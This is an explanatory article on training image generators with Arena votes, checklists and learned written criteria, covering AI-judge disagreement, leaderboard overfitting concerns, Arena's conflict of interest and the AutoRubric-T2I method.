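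The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, but they changed which prompts the generator won on. The generator trained with vetoes clearly lost to the original on 234 prompts and the one trained without them on 204, with only 92 prompts in common. Averaging the two generators' weights combined some of their strengths and gave the best result in every column.

The AI judges disagree about which scorer is better. Gemini preferred the generators trained with the Arena scorer, while GPT-5.4 mostly preferred those trained with PickScore, a CLIP-based scorer from 2023 that was trained on about a tenth as many votes. For the generators in the third row, the gaps are 6 and 5 points in opposite directions. The judges' preferences are therefore much clearer evidence for the checklists than for the larger scorer.

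### Live votes

Ban and colleagues also entered their generators on Arena's leaderboard, where people compared them blind with other generators.

| Generator | Original | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1133 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 | 69 |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | 20 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 69 points means winning about 60% of votes against the original, and a lead of 20 means winning about 53%. The 69-point gain is far larger than its margin of error, but the 20-point gain is only a little larger than its margin, which is about 14 points if the two scores' errors are independent. The trained Ideogram 4 passed every other open generator on the leaderboard but remained 37 points behind Google's Nano Banana 2, a closed model.

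The live result matters because the other tests have weaknesses. Ban and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed, and they chose the best saved version using the same 1,000 prompts they used to report its win rate. When they tested the chosen FLUX.2-dev versions on 791 prompts from MMRB2, the final generator's win rate fell from 66.0% to 60.1%. They attribute the drop to simpler prompts, but some of it could come from choosing the versions on the original prompts.

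AI judges also often disagree with people. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier model than the main judge here, picked the experts' choice in 70.8% of MMRB2's image pairs. Average verdicts are more reliable than single ones. In the *Arena-T2I Hard* experiments, people cast 1,899 votes comparing six alternatives with a generator trained with both PickScore and a checklist. They preferred that generator to each alternative, as the AI judge had.

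The live votes use new prompts and don't depend on the AI judges. But they don't include a comparison of the Arena scorer with PickScore, so they can't settle the disagreement between Gemini and GPT-5.4.

### Training for the voters who do the ranking

Arena trained the scorer on votes from its own website, and the training prompts and the votes used to measure success came from there too. A gain on Arena may therefore partly reflect a closer fit to its users and their prompts rather than images that people elsewhere would like better.

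Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made this objection about Arena's ranking of language models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts drawn from Arena. They concluded that access to the data lets developers fit their models to the leaderboard without making them better in general. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

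Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would respond. The FLUX.2 result now provides an example with human voters for images, where training on Arena's votes and prompts, together with the checklists, substantially raised a generator's standing on Arena.

There is a good case for training on these votes anyway. LMArena argues that helping models fit the preferences of millions of people is good. It also says that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so a model can't do well by memorising old ones. When someone votes for the new FLUX.2 image for their own new prompt, the vote reflects a real preference. For a developer who wants to please users like these, Arena votes are the right data to train on, with new votes as the test. But the developer can't use them to find out whether other people share the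 voters' taste, or to detect mistakes that the voters overlook.

Rankings can differ a lot between sites. On Arena, Ideogram 4 scored 89 points higher than OpenAI's GPT Image 1, although the two scores come from snapshots taken some months apart. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which has its own voters and prompts, the gap was one point. The generators' settings may also have differed. Testing the trained generators on a second site would help show how far their gains carry over.

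Arena's business adds a conflict of interest. LMArena (2026) says it earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. It now also tests its own generators on the leaderboard it runs, and it has access to all the votes. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposed releasing all Arena data, which would let every developer train on it. Ban and colleagues plan to release only 1,000 training prompts for use with PickScore. FLUX.2-dev reached a win rate of 61.5% with that setup. Other developers could repeat that run, but not the main one without the Arena scorer.

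Arena also uses reward models to give new models provisional scores before enough people have voted. A generator trained against a similar reward model could get an inflated provisional score. Arena labels these scores and updates them as human votes arrive, which limits the harm.

### AutoRubric-T2I: written criteria learned from votes

The checklists show which requirements an image missed, but the preference score is still a single number with no explanation. Kao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Arena papers, replaced that number with a list of written criteria and learned the weight of each from votes. The same list applies to every prompt. The score of an image y for a prompt x is

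s(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + w_N s_N(x, y),

where s₁ is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image meets the first criterion, and w₁ is that criterion's weight.

The method starts with 256 voted pairs. A vision-language model looks at each pair, explains why the winner might have won and turns the explanation into general criteria. A judge model then scores both images on every criterion, and a program fits a weight for each criterion with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose two criteria have weights of 2 and 1. If the first image scores 0.9 and 0.5 on them and the second scores 0.4 and 0.8, the score difference is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, which predicts a 67% chance of a vote for the first image.

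The fit also includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This drives the weights of redundant criteria to exactly zero, and the program drops those criteria. It also drops criteria with negative weights, so meeting a criterion never lowers an image's score. The model then examines the pairs that the list still gets wrong and proposes criteria that might explain them, and the program refits the weights.

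The table shows how often each method picked the human choice, in percent. The learned criteria come from pairs in HPSv3's data.

| Method | MMRB2 | HPSv3's own test |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 59.4 | 74.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, comparing images directly | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with learned criteria | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, comparing images directly | 70.8 | 65.6 |
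| Gemini 3 Flash with learned criteria | 70.8 | 70.0 |

With 256 votes, the smaller judge beat HPSv3 on MMRB2, though HPSv3 was 10 points ahead on votes like those it had trained on. The criteria raised Gemini's agreement with HPSv3's voters by 4 points but didn't make it more accurate on MMRB2. The judge model supplies most of the knowledge about images, and the votes mainly determine which criteria count and how much. Large numbers of votes can still help. Arena reports that an image scorer trained on more than 3 million pairs beat the next-best scorer that rates images one at a time by over 9 points on MMRB2.

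Kao and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the learned criteria as the reward. This raised the model's score from 61.0 to 62.7 on the short prompts of UniGenBench++, which tests how well images follow detailed instructions. Using HPSv3 as the reward instead lowered the score to 58.8. For a prompt about a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator trained with HPSv3 added a person who wasn't in the prompt, while the one trained with the criteria did not.

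In a small study, 30 people chose the best of four generators' images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the image from the generator trained on the criteria 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The reported interval of 40.7% to 48.9% is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 600 choices were independent, though they covered only 20 prompts.

Written criteria may not be the best replacement for a preference score. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues kept the checklist for the prompt but replaced PickScore with a checklist of questions about looks, which scored 1.7 points worse and needed about ten times as much computation. However, they did not use votes to select or weight those questions, so criteria learned with Kao and colleagues' method might do better.
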